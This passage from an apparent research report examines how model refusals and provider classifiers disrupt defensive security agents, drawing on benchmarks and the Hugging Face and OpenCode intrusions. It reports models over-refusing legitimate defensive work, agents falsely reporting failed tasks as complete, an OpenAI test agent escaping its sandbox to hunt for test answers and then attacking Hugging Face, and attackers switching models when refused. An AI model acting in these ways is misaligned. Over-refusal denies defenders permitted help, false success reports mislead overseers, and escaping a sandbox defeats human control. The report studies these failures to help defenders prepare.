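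The two remaining closed models also did poorly at separating safe demonstrations from risky ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 93.0% of the safe demonstrations but only 75.8% of the risky ones. GPT-5.6 Terra refused only 3.8% of the safe ones (6 of 157) and 12.8% of the risky ones (35 of 273).

Analysis is closer to ordinary defensive work, and the models' refusal rates on it varied widely. GPT-6 Astra refused 5 of the 430 requests. The published rates imply about 104 refusals for GPT-5.6 Sol and about 209, nearly half, for Claude Opus 5.5. The result for Opus 5.5 is surprising because Anthropic says that scanning source code should get past its classifiers. Anthropic also says, in its description of the earlier Opus 5, that the safeguards permit searching source code for vulnerabilities at all access levels.

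One possible explanation is that a classifier mistook the agent's probing for an attack. In more than half of the tasks, the agent could also interact with a running copy of the vulnerable software, and it may have probed that copy to confirm a flaw. Saebo and colleagues don't report what triggered the individual blocks.

The figure for Opus 5.5 also overstates how much work would stop in practice. The researchers ended the run and counted a refusal whenever the provider switched to a fallback model. All but five of the refusals for Opus 5.5 were such switches. A customer who accepted the fallback model might still have got an analysis from it. The researchers ran each task only once per model, so a repeat would give somewhat different numbers.

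Provider filters and fallbacks accounted for 99.5% of the closed models' refusals. A program like Campbell's, which searches a model's reply for apologies, could miss most of these, because a blocked request may get no reply from the model. The share is this high partly because a filter's block ended the test run, so the model had no chance to refuse later in its own words.

The three open-weight models rarely refused. GLM 5.3 never did, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused 5 of 1,290 requests, and MiMo V2.6 Pro refused 10. They helped with attacks just as readily, and succeeded on between 59% and 64% of the risky requests whose results the researchers could check.

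A low refusal rate doesn't guarantee better results. When Opus 5.5 accepted a safe request, it completed the work correctly 78.1% of the time, compared with 60.3% for Opus 4.8. A team that compared the two only by refusal rate would overlook the more accurate model.

Providers publish refusal rates for harmless prompts, but a security team shouldn't expect the same rates in its work. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* gives a rate of 0.08% for Claude Opus 4.1, and Anthropic says that Opus 5 has among the lowest rates of any recent model. Both results are for benign requests in general, most of which look nothing like an attack. CyberDualEval is much closer to security work, but it covers only software vulnerabilities, so it doesn't give a rate for triaging alerts or explaining a script found on a laptop.

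### Telling the model that the work is authorized

Campbell and colleagues warn that telling a model a request is authorized could make it more likely to refuse. The models in their study refused 21.8% of the prompts with authorization wording and 11.6% of those without. A developer could therefore increase refusals by writing in an agent's standing instructions that it works for the company's security team and has permission to analyse threats. The researchers suggest that a justification may mark the request as sensitive, or that models have learned to distrust such claims because attackers make them too.

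Their category is broader than explicit permission, though, and includes prompts with phrases such as "our network", "pentest" or "defender". A question about Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, could therefore count as a claim of authorization. "Pentest" also names an activity that models treat cautiously anyway, so a model may have refused because of the activity rather than the claim.

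The highest refusal rate in the study, 50.0%, was for prompts that contained both an attack word and authorization wording. The rate for prompts with an attack word alone was 28.7%. The paper doesn't give the counts, but the published rates suggest that about 10 of an estimated 118 prompts with an attack word also had authorization wording, so the 50.0% may come from 5 refusals in 10 prompts. If the authorization wording made no difference, chance would produce five or more refusals in 10 prompts about 15% of the time.

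The researchers also removed the authorization wording from refused prompts and retried them. The refusal rate for the group fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, which they take as evidence that the wording caused some of the refusals. But a model can refuse a prompt once and answer it on the next attempt. If the researchers retried only the refused prompts, as their description suggests, the rate could fall but could not rise. They also needed to retry the same prompts unchanged, to see how many would have been answered anyway. The group was small, and the drop amounts to only about ten prompts.

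Saebo and colleagues tried something similar with newer models. They began 50 of their tasks with an introduction in which the user claimed to be a student with a lab assignment, a security engineer, a penetration tester with written authorization, or someone running a benchmark. The introductions barely changed how three of the five models responded.

Opus 5.5 became more cautious when requests came with an introduction. It accepted 53.4% of the safe requests without one and between 37.0% (with the student's introduction) and 50.7% with one. GPT-5.6 Terra became more permissive. With the student's introduction, its refusal rate for risky requests fell from 54.5% to 20.8%, while it accepted as many safe requests as before.

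The effect of authorization wording therefore depends on the model. It may do nothing, make the model refuse more legitimate requests, or weaken a safeguard. A developer can find out which only by testing the agent's instructions on the model that will run it, and by repeating the test when the model changes.

Campbell reports that models seemed somewhat more willing to respond when a defender described an attack that was already causing damage, though he gives no figures. He says this benefit disappeared once the prompt included attack words or a claim of authorization.

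### What a single prompt does not reveal

An agent sends many requests in one conversation, and the earlier ones can affect how the model treats the next. Yang and colleagues tested this by inserting two made-up replies before an ambiguous question, both showing the model refusing that same question. The share of full answers fell from 75.3% to 57.8%. When the made-up replies showed the model agreeing to help, the share rose to 81.0%. The fake refusals hardly affected benign questions, 397 of 400 of which still got full answers. An agent that keeps a refused turn in its conversation may therefore get less help with later borderline requests, even if no classifier is involved.

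Working in steps can have a similar effect. In another test, the researchers preceded each request with a conversation that asked for an explanation, then an assessment of feasibility, then a limited demonstration. Full answers fell from 74.2% to 57.2% across all three risk levels, and from 199 to 180 out of 200 for the benign questions. The effect varied by model, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra gave more full answers after the longer conversation. The conversations were scripted, but a defensive agent's requests also build on earlier steps, so tests with isolated questions could underestimate how often it will fail to get a full answer.

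A refusal can also come late in a task. In CyberDualEval, Astra refused almost immediately in nearly every case, but Opus 4.8 had processed an average of about 247,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) before it was stopped. A test that checks only the first reply would count a task stopped this late as accepted.

Weak answers are even harder to count. *Beyond Refusal* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary open-weight models with publicly available versions that other developers had modified to refuse less. Both versions usually gave usable answers when asked to find and classify vulnerabilities, so outright refusals were not the main problem. The gap was much larger when the researchers asked a Gemma model to repair Java programs. They judged 29.9% of the ordinary version's patches usable, compared with 67.8% of the modified version's. Only 9.0% of the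 ordinary version's patches produced code that compiled into a runnable program, compared with 32.8% of the modified version's.

The modified versions were better at only some tasks. The ordinary Gemma model often did better at detecting and classifying vulnerabilities when the prompt used neutral code-review language, although this advantage could shrink when the researchers added authorization or more security terms to the prompt. They acknowledge that the modification may have changed more than the refusals, so safety training may not explain the whole gap between the models.

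Most refusal counts would not include a patch that doesn't compile. Campbell and colleagues wanted to include poor answers in theirs, but their program searched for phrases of refusal and warning, so it would have missed a vague answer that sounded helpful.

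## What one refusal does to an agent's task

Refusal rates measure single requests, but a security team needs the whole investigation finished. In the laptop case, the model has just declined to explain the PowerShell script. Campbell and colleagues expect an agent in this position to fail silently. That is only one possible outcome, and the harness often determines which one occurs.

### What can follow a refused step

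The run may halt because the harness treats the refusal as the end of the task and returns whatever the agent has produced so far. An operator who opens the case finds a timeline that stops at the script, with no verdict. Unless the harness logged it, she can't tell the refusal from a crash or a timeout.

The agent may keep sending the same request because the harness treats the refusal as a temporary fault or because nothing limits the number of attempts. The operator sees a case that has been open far too long and a request count that rises without any new findings. She may not notice the problem from the bill, because some refusals are free.

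The harness may skip the refused step. The agent then looks up the addresses the laptop contacted and writes a report about them, with no paragraph on the script. The operator will notice the omission only if she knows what the report should have contained.

The refusal may also end up in the report as a finding. If the harness expects an explanation of the script, it will store the sentence "I can't help with malicious code" under "analysis". An operator who reads that field will see the problem, but a program that scans it for "malicious" could record a verdict that the model never gave. *Anthropic Stop Reasons in Production*, a developer's blog post, describes a hypothetical support ticket about a polite refusal that the software logged as a normal answer and showed to the user. The developer claims that most response-handling code he has seen treats every stop reason alike.

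A refusal partway through a repair can leave a change half made. Suppose an intruder has stolen the password of the account that runs the company's backups. The agent sets a new password, then asks its model to help search the servers for copies of the old one, so that it can update the backup programs. That search looks like an intruder harvesting passwords, and the model refuses. The backup programs still use the old password, so the overnight backups fail with login errors, and the operator may well suspect the intruder.

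Agents sometimes refuse after they have started a task. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave agents harmful tasks and checked whether each refusal came before or after the first tool call. A small percentage of the refusals came after it. The researchers worried about attacks the agent had already partly carried out, but in defensive work a late refusal would leave a repair partly finished.

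The worst outcome is that the agent reports the task complete when the refusal left it unfinished. The operator sees a closed case and a summary, just as she would after a real success. Skipping the refused script is a milder outcome, but it becomes the same silent failure if the agent then writes a confident verdict.

### Why silent failure is worse than a halt

A halt delays the work until someone notices. If the run stops at 3 a.m. and the day shift starts at 7 a.m., an analyst gets the script four hours late. The delay matters when an intruder is active, but the case is still open, and she can see what is missing and start there.

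A silent failure loses the same four hours, and then nobody comes back to the case. The team may not get another chance to catch the intruder until he next does something visible, which could be weeks later. Because of the wrong verdict, the team never blocks the addresses inside the script, and if the same attachment turns up on a second laptop, an agent that looks up earlier cases will find one marked harmless. The team also counts the case as a success, which is a reason to give the agent more work.

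A harness can also do harm by halting runs too readily. In an experiment in *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), the harness required agents to mark their progress and stopped any run with a missing marker. It ended 22.7% of runs for a missing marker and only 1.6% because an agent had claimed completion too early. None of the stopped agents had finished, though some might have if left alone. The paper advises treating an agent's progress report as a clue, not as the only authority, when the surrounding software can work out the state of the task from its own records.

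### Agents that report unfinished work as done

Agents often claim success after failing, at least in other kinds of work. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, analysed 9,876 runs in which agents handled simulated customer-service requests, such as changing a flight. Judged by the final state of the system, 1,730 runs failed. In 616 of these (36%), the agent's closing message still claimed a completed action.

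The share was 45% for airline tasks and 48% for retail, where only the agent could change the records. It was 3% for telecom support, where the simulated customer could check whether the fix had worked. Advani cautions that one setting of this kind isn't enough to show that the checking caused the lower share. Still, an unattended security agent is closer to the airline case, because the accountant is asleep and can't say whether the laptop is safe.

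Models also differed widely. GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. The latter reasons at length before it answers, but it tended to use that reasoning to argue that an action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

An agent's design can guarantee that it reports success even when it fails. Advani also looked at AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, where the agent ends by writing "success" or "fail" to a database. Two of the four agent designs always wrote "success" when they finished, whatever had happened. Under the other two designs, agents that failed and reported a status wrote "success" 75.8% of the time. Those agents ran on older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

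More recent systems also report success on tasks they failed. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) describes a system in which several agents operate computer screens in parallel. That system reported success on 111 of the 125 tasks it failed.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with records of what the agents had done. It found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the reports. The reports included those on successful work, and the false or unsupported claim could be minor. In a separate set of 339 claims from cases where the agent admitted a problem after a user challenged it, 69.3% overstated the agent's success.

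In one of those cases, an agent said it had repaired a database's set-up, but its new routine discarded every instruction it was meant to run. The user found out by restarting the server. Dealing with such a problem took an average of 4.3 further user messages and about 13 minutes of the agent's running time, and an unattended agent has no user to send those messages.

Asking the agent to check its own work may not help. In one case from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a developer asked an agent to verify a job item by item. The agent reported that all ten items were complete, and the developer immediately hit an error caused by a missing database column.

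None of these studies set out to measure what agents do after a safety refusal. Refusals might lead to fewer false reports than other failures, because a reply such as "I can't help with that" already shows that the work wasn't done. Advani's method would count such a closing message as an honest failure. The risk of a false report is greater when a different model writes the final report, or when a classifier leaves an empty reply with no explanation.

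### When one agent depends on another

Suppose the company divides the laptop case among three agents, with one reading the logs, one analysing the malware and one writing the report. If the malware agent's model refuses, the report-writing agent has only the information that the malware agent passes on.

*The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) examines a common set-up in which each agent receives the previous agent's text without any information about its source or reliability. When the paper tracked invented facts through a chain of agents, the chance that an error escaped detection rose from 24.6% at the first handover to 89.3% at the last. A refusal could become just as hard to spot once an agent has paraphrased it as "no further details available".

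To an observer, a refusing agent may look like one with little to contribute. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts 456 runs in which agents failed to communicate properly. In 186 of them, an agent repeated others, abstained, returned a blank or "UNKNOWN", or otherwise added little. This category isn't limited to safety refusals, so the count doesn't show how common they were.

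Later agents sometimes stop a failure at one handover from reaching the final result, according to *EAIR* (2026), a study of simulated company workflows. In one workflow, confidential pay details never reached the person asking, although performance ratings did in 21 of 30 runs. But the agent that relayed the answers forwarded 70 of the 73 confidential details it received, so a security team shouldn't count on the next agent to catch a bad handover.

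### The chance of finishing a task

A task with several steps can fail often even if the model answers most requests. Let pᵢ be the probability that the model refuses step i after answering all the earlier ones. If the task needs every step and the agent gets one attempt at each, the probability of finishing is ∏(1 − pᵢ), the product of the chances of getting through each step.

Campbell and colleagues found refusal rates of 0.189 for incident response, 0.343 for malware analysis and 0.438 for system hardening. At those rates, an agent that makes one request of each kind has about a 30% chance (0.811 × 0.657 × 0.562) of getting through all three without a refusal.

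A second attempt at a step may succeed. Let qᵢ be the probability that the second attempt at step i fails, given that the first one did. The agent is then stuck at step i with probability pᵢqᵢ, so each factor in the product becomes 1 − pᵢqᵢ.

The refusal rate alone doesn't determine q. A model that refuses 34.3% of malware questions may refuse the same ones every time, in which case q is 1 and a retry is useless. Or it may refuse each question at random 34.3% of the time, in which case q is 0.343 and a retry usually works.

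| Chance that a second attempt also fails | Chance of finishing all three steps |
|---|---|
| q = 1 (the refusal always repeats) | 30% |
| q = 0.5 | 59% |
| q = p (the attempts are independent) | 69% |

If the agent resends the same content, q is probably closer to 1, because the same model or filter checks the same script. Anthropic also warns that its streaming classifiers will keep refusing until the developer resets the conversation.

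Repeated tests of ordinary prompts also suggest that refusals tend to recur. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models 20 times each, varying the randomness settings. Depending on the model, 72% to 82% of the requests got the same type of response every time (a refusal, partial help or full help). Requests about hacking were less stable than average. For 22% of them, fewer than 16 of the 20 responses were of the same type. Larsen also found that responses varied more for requests the models were more willing to answer, so retrying may work more often for a borderline defensive question than for these harmful requests.

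Rewording might lower q, but the evidence is limited to about 30 refused prompts. If Campbell and colleagues removed the authorization wording and retried only those prompts, about 63% failed again, which would give the agent a 50% chance of finishing the three steps.

More attempts would help if each had an independent chance of success. If q were 0.5 every time, three retries would raise the chance of finishing to 88%. But a request that has already failed three times is probably one the model refuses consistently, so later retries would achieve less.

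The example also assumes that refusals at different steps are unrelated. If the same cases were refused at every step, the chance of finishing with one attempt per step could be as high as 56%, the chance of getting through hardening alone. If refusals at different steps overlapped as little as possible, it could be as low as 3%.

The example shows how refusals add up over several steps and why a retry may recover less than a team expects. Its percentages can't be used to predict how a real agent will do, because the rates come from single chat prompts to 2024 models.

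### How refusals change as the conversation grows

An agent's refusal rate can also change during a task, as logs and tool results pile up in the conversation. Hadeliya and colleagues tested the effect of prompt length with AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks that an agent carries out with simulated tools. They padded the prompt with up to 200,000 tokens, usually random ones, and measured how often each model refused.

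As the prompt grew, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80%, to about 10% according to the paper's abstract but to about half the starting level according to its results section. GPT-5's rate stayed high throughout. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate changed little until the prompt approached the model's maximum length, then jumped.

A model's refusal rate can rise without the model becoming more cautious. The researchers suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals, and long prompts also made the models worse at harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on these tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero. A team whose agent stalls late in a long investigation therefore can't assume that a refusal caused it.

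The researchers compared padding positions on two models, and both models' scores fell faster when the padding came after the task description. An agent's tool results also come after its original goal. But the padding was random tokens, which differ from real logs, and the researchers caution that code or tool output could have a different effect.

A longer conversation gives a classifier more material to flag. In *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy"*, a thread on the forum for the coding tool Cursor, a user reported being blocked while building a work scheduler for an assembly line. The reply said, second-hand, that Anthropic's filter examines the project's code as well as the full chat.

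### Agents that refuse less than chat models

Giving a model tools can make it refuse less. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared matched versions of the same requests, written for plain chat and for a model with tools, such as a tool for sending wire transfers. In chat, the five open-weight models refused between 44% and 76% of the harmful requests. When they had tools, they made unsafe tool calls for between 10% and 52% of the requests they had refused in chat, depending on the model.

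To find out why, the researchers identified a pattern in each model's internal activity associated with refusal. The pattern was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. Restoring it prevented only some of the unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the model from using a tool at all, so the weakening explains only part of the difference. Prompt wording may also explain some of it, since the prompts for models with tools mentioned those tools.

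*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) reports similar behaviour in six models, including GPT-5.2 and a Claude model. With neutral instructions, the models attempted a forbidden call in 76% to 89% of the interactions in which they used any tool. Instructions that stressed safety made all six more careful.

*A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* reports that six of eight frontier models never refused to look for vulnerabilities in real systems. In CyberDualEval, however, some hosted models had high refusal rates.

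Provider filters may account for part of the contrast. Gupta and colleagues tested open-weight models, so their results show how the models themselves behave. A filter around a hosted model can block a request that the model would have answered. Refusal rates measured in chat could therefore overstate refusals for a defensive agent on an open-weight model and understate them for one on a hosted model with strict classifiers.

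### Whether a capable agent recovers on its own

A natural objection is that one refusal shouldn't ruin an investigation, because agents in 2026 work for hours on software projects and try something else when a command fails.

Agents can recover from many failures. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, lists several that the program retries automatically. If a request is too long, Claude Code tries again with a smaller limit on the reply. If the model announces a tool call but doesn't make one, Claude Code asks for the call up to two more times. A capable agent can also find another way to the same evidence. If a malware-analysis tool declines to explain the laptop's script, the agent might write a small program to decode the text and extract the web addresses.

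But a capable agent may also carry on without the evidence. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) removed articles from a searchable copy of Wikipedia so that it no longer contained the answers to certain questions. Their search tool then reported to the agent that it had found nothing reliable. This message was about missing evidence rather than a safety refusal, but an agent could receive a similar one when a provider blocks one of its helpers.

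The researchers wanted the agents to admit that they didn't know. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 57% of the time with the tool's message, up from 28% without it. For the stronger Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the rate rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%. Sonnet 5.5 searched more, but both models usually answered from memory. They were right without any supporting passage in 39% of cases and gave a wrong or hedged answer in about 43%. Search-R1, a small model trained to use search tools, almost never admitted that it didn't know. In 72% of its wrong answers after a refusal, its reasoning described a finding it had never seen.

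Telling the two strongest models in advance to answer "unknown" when they had no evidence helped a little. With that instruction, they did so 17.3% of the time.

Memory can help a model answer questions about Wikipedia, but no model has memorised a script that someone wrote last week, so an agent that filled in the missing content would be guessing. It might also be more willing to admit that it doesn't know, since it would have nothing plausible to recall, but the experiment doesn't test that.

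A classifier block is harder to recover from, because the agent relies on the model to detect failures, and the model does nothing until the harness sends another request. A more capable model doesn't change this, and providers put their strictest filters on their most capable models.

Noticing a refusal also does not undo what the agent has already done. Even if the agent knows why the backups are failing, it still needs a model that will help it find the old passwords.

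## What blocked defensive work costs

Two companies have publicly described how refusals delayed their response to a real intrusion. Hugging Face met refusals in July 2026 while reconstructing an attack on its systems. OpenCode, which makes a coding agent, met them in October, when attackers spent 48 hours trying to get in.

### Hugging Face, July 2026

The intruder at Hugging Face was also an AI agent. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and the agent broke out of the test environment to look for the test's answers, which it guessed Hugging Face might store. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reprints the summary of Hugging Face's technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

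An analyst who spent one minute on each action would need 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks, to review the log. The team instead gave it to AI agents, which had to establish the order of events, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. The team first used hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of genuine attack commands and malicious code.

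Hugging Face didn't name these models in its first disclosure on 16 July, but it did in the technical timeline it released on 27 July. According to the passage quoted in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), Anthropic's Opus and Fable models "refused a large part of that work", so some of it got through.

The team moved the analysis to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it ran on its own machines. Hugging Face says its agents did in hours what would usually take days. That comparison is between AI analysis and the usual methods, so it doesn't measure the delay the refusals caused. But it suggests that a company with no second model would have needed days to do the same work.

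Without GLM-5.2, Hugging Face's team might also have missed many of the secrets, such as access tokens, that the intruder had obtained. The intruder had split up, scrambled and compressed much of the data it moved around. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze, a simple search of the logs found only 25% of the secrets that the full analysis later recovered. The team found the rest after using GLM-5.2 to work out the scrambling scheme. A team that stopped at the simple search could have left those remaining secrets valid and in an intruder's hands. However, Hugging Face also began replacing secrets as a precaution, which would have covered some of them, and a skilled analyst might have worked out the scheme by hand.

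The refusals can't have delayed the analysis by more than about four days. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", and by then it had already switched to GLM-5.2 and run the main analysis.

The refusals may not have given the intruder any extra time inside. The log runs up to the intruder's last action, so the team must have done at least some of the analysis after the attack ended. A refusal at that stage delays finding out what the intruder took. That delay can still be harmful, because a stolen key works until someone cancels it.

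Some of Hugging Face's costs came from the attack itself and from a fault in the company's alerting, rather than from the refusals. Rob T. Lee, writing for SANS, a security training organisation, says that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because it couldn't tell leftover test code from real malware. The company also lost time because its security software recognised the attack but didn't rate it as serious enough to page the on-call team, as Hatagale explains in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*. This delay may well have done more harm than the refusals, because the intruder was still active. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

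### OpenCode, October 2026

Attackers broke into an old OpenCode system that the company was about to shut down. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* dates the breach to the night before 17 October. The system held keys that customers of OpenCode Console, a paid service, had stored so that the service could use AI models on their accounts. The breach affected 1.4% of Console users. Some learned of it from their bills before OpenCode told them, and one put his losses at $1,700, according to Infobae's *Hackers vulneraron OpenCode* (2026).

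Dax Raad, a co-founder of OpenCode, said that the attackers tried to get into its systems continuously for 48 hours, and that his team had to keep defensive AI agents running the whole time. The models behind this work then began to refuse because the malicious code they were analysing triggered their safety filters, which Raad called frustrating. The team eventually got access to Daybreak Blue, which TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* describes as OpenAI's tier for approved defenders, covering malware analysis and incident response. Raad said this improved the team's ability to investigate, according to UA.News' *Incident at OpenCode Console affected 1.4% of users*, which summarises TechCrunch's coverage.

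OpenCode's experience is closer to the laptop case than Hugging Face's is, because OpenCode was running agents around the clock against attackers who were still active. But its staff were watching too, and they dealt with the refusals themselves.

The $1,700 loss came from stolen keys, and nobody has linked it to the refusals. If the attackers took the keys before the models began to refuse, a faster analysis couldn't have prevented the theft. It might have helped OpenCode warn its customers sooner, although the company emailed them the morning after the breach.

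### What the two cases leave out

At both companies, people noticed the refusals and changed models. Neither company has published how long this took or identified any resulting damage. The cases show that refusals obstruct real incident response, but not how much harm this does.

Public accounts also contain little information about silent failures, because a company can't report a failure it doesn't know about. Most accounts will therefore come from teams that spotted the problem.

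Both companies were also unusually well placed to recover. Hugging Face distributes open-weight models and had the machines to run a large one. OpenCode builds software on top of the providers' models, and OpenAI was already working with it to restore customers' access after the theft. A hospital with two security staff might need days to make the same change, or might not know it was possible.

### Estimating the cost of a refusal

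A rough estimate of the average delay per investigation is p × (N + R). Here p is the chance that a refusal stops a step the investigation needs, N is the time until someone notices, and R is the time it then takes to get the step done another way.

Whether the delay matters depends on how fast the intruder moves. Security companies often measure this as breakout time, the time between an intruder's first foothold and the move to another machine. Hugging Face's timeline of one attack covers later, more damaging steps. According to Hatagale, the attacking agent took about 13 hours to go from running code in one small part of the system to holding administrator rights over several groups of servers. The last stretch took 2 hours and 50 minutes. According to noze, the agent gained full control of one server at 19:53 on 11 July and had the administrator rights by 22:43. It carried out 7,677 actions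 that day, or about one every 11 seconds.

Suppose the intruder gets into the accounts department's laptop at 3 a.m. and sets off the alert immediately. The agent needs to know what the script does before it can isolate the laptop. Assume the model refuses one such request in three, roughly the rate Campbell and colleagues recorded for malware analysis, and that automatic retries fail. Once an analyst takes over, she needs an hour to understand the script and isolate the laptop.

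If an analyst is on call, the harness pages her when the model refuses, and she is at her computer 15 minutes later. She isolates the laptop at 4:15 a.m. That is in time to stop an intruder who needs 13 hours and would have reached his goal at 4 p.m. It is also in time to stop one who already has full control of the laptop, needs only 2 hours and 50 minutes, and would have reached his goal at 5:50 a.m.

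If nobody is watching, the run halts and waits for the day shift. On a weekday, an analyst finds it at 7 a.m. and isolates the laptop at 8 a.m., which stops the slower intruder but is more than two hours too late to stop the faster one. If the run halts early on a Saturday and nobody looks until Monday morning, both intruders succeed. Weekends are a realistic worry because the agent's busiest day at Hugging Face, 11 July, was a Saturday.

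| Situation | Delay if the model refuses | Average delay over all cases | In time for a 13-hour intruder? | In time for a 2 h 50 min intruder? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person on call | 1 h 15 min | 25 min | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody watching, run halts on a weekday | 5 h | 1 h 40 min | Yes | No |
| Nobody watching, run halts early on a Saturday | 53 h | 17 h 40 min | No | No |
| Nobody watching, agent wrongly closes the case | Until something else reveals the intruder | Unknown | Probably not | Probably not |

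The average delay can understate the risk. On a weekday with nobody watching, two in three investigations have no delay and one in three is five hours late. The average is 1 hour and 40 minutes, but an intruder who needs 2 hours and 50 minutes finishes before the response every time the model refuses. It is better to multiply p by the damage that a late response would allow. If that damage were $600,000, the expected loss would be $200,000 per intrusion on an unwatched weekday, and close to zero with a person on call.

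Refusals also burden the person on call, because most alerts are false alarms. Suppose the agent examines 600 suspicious scripts a year, and three of them belong to real intruders. If the model refuses one request in three, the team gets about 200 call-outs a year, and only one of them involves a real intrusion. An analyst who is repeatedly woken for harmless scripts will eventually start ignoring the pages. If the model refused only one request in 20, there would be 30 call-outs a year, and a refusal would affect a real intrusion about once in seven years.

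A model probably refuses malicious scripts more often than harmless ones, because scripts from real intrusions contain the kind of material that triggers safeguards. Suppose one script in 200 is malicious, and the model refuses 90% of the malicious scripts and 2% of the harmless ones. A team that measured only the overall refusal rate would get about 2.4% and might decide that it had no problem, even though refusals would block nine in ten investigations of malicious scripts. The team should therefore measure refusals separately on samples of real malware.

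The one-hour recovery estimate is also optimistic if the intruder keeps working. At the rate of the agent's busiest day at Hugging Face, a five-hour delay adds about 1,600 actions to the log that somebody has to analyse. The Hugging Face team lists the volume of evidence among the ways AI attackers make a defender's job harder, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*.

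An account-wide block would delay every open investigation. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, warned that responders can't risk having their account flagged in the middle of an incident (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*).

Thirteen hours is also only the time one agent took in one attack. An intruder who needed half an hour would finish before even the on-call analyst could respond, so the team could stop the attack only if the harness recovered from the refusal without waiting for a person.

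### Whether attackers escape the rules that bind defenders

Hugging Face describes an "asymmetry problem" in which providers' safeguards blocked its forensic work while no usage policy restrained the attacker. Campbell and colleagues and Cisco Talos argue more generally that criminals can pick a model that doesn't refuse, but a company that follows its provider's rules has to accept the refusals. If that is right, safeguards mostly slow down people they were not meant to stop.

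The argument depends on whether attackers avoid the safeguards, and on how hard that is for them. The Hugging Face attack is weaker evidence for it than it first appeared. When the company wrote its disclosure, it didn't know which model had carried out the attack. According to Hatagale, OpenAI had switched off its production classifiers and reduced the models' refusals to measure what they could do, so no criminal had bypassed the safeguards. In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Randolph Barr, security chief at the vendor Cequence Security, contrasts an attacker with "zero usage restrictions" with a defender whose work the safeguards blocked. That contrast is fair for this incident, but ordinary criminals can't get OpenAI to switch off its safeguards.

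Criminals use hosted models even with the safeguards on. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that someone had used Claude Code to steal credentials, break into networks and write extortion demands in a campaign against at least 17 organisations. It banned the accounts, according to PC Gamer's *The vibes are bad because 'vibe hacking' is real*. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on his own machine doesn't risk a ban. This one used Claude anyway, which suggests that hosted models offer criminals something worth the risk, perhaps better results or easier setup.

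The safeguards may not have hindered these attackers much. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* analyses more than 1,000 sessions in which attackers used hosted models, as well as tools and logs that record break-ins at 14 or more companies. Across those sessions, GPT-5.2-Codex produced one policy violation message and Claude Opus 4.5 produced nine. The researchers got several such messages from Claude while just building a tool to examine the logs. This is more troubling than the usual asymmetry argument, because both sides were using hosted models and the defenders still triggered the safeguards.

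The researchers don't say how many requests they made, so readers can't tell whether Claude refused them more often than it refused the attackers. A count of policy violation messages could also miss refusals that the model wrote in its own words. The attackers' models are also old by the standards of late 2026. Opus 4.5 isn't among the seven models that Anthropic lists as able to return a classifier block, so a newer model might have been much harder for the attackers to use.

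Current safeguards stop many direct requests for attacks, since most of the closed models in CyberDualEval refused every risky request. But the open-weight models rarely refused, so an attacker can switch to one of those when a closed model refuses.

The benefit of the safeguards depends largely on how much better the hosted model is than the best open-weight model. An attacker who is refused and has to switch loses a lot of ability if the gap is wide, but little more than the time it takes to switch if it is narrow. The same is true for a defender. Forlini cites reports that GLM-5.2 was about as good as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which helps to explain why Hugging Face could finish its work after switching. A narrow gap weakens the case for strict safeguards, but it also makes refusals less harmful to any defender who has an open-weight model ready.

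Attackers can also switch between hosted models. Edge Briefing AI, a newsletter, describes someone attacking government systems who turned to GPT-4.1 whenever Claude refused. The account is second-hand, but the method is simple and plausible. Hugging Face did the same thing when it changed models.

Hatagale points out that an attacker can take as long as he likes to talk a model past its rules, while a defender is already under attack when the model refuses. On this view, attackers have an advantage in time, which defenders can reduce by preparing. Hugging Face draws the same lesson and advises companies to test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

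Defenders also have the advantage of being able to prove who they are. Diana Kelley, security chief at the vendor Noma Security, told SecureWorld that the safeguards were less of a problem than the lack of a verified way for incident responders to bypass them. Her claim that no leading provider offered one was probably too strong, since TechRadar reported that OpenAI's Daybreak programme started in June 2026 with an access scheme for authorised security work. But a scheme helps only those who join it in time, and OpenCode joined after the refusals had begun.

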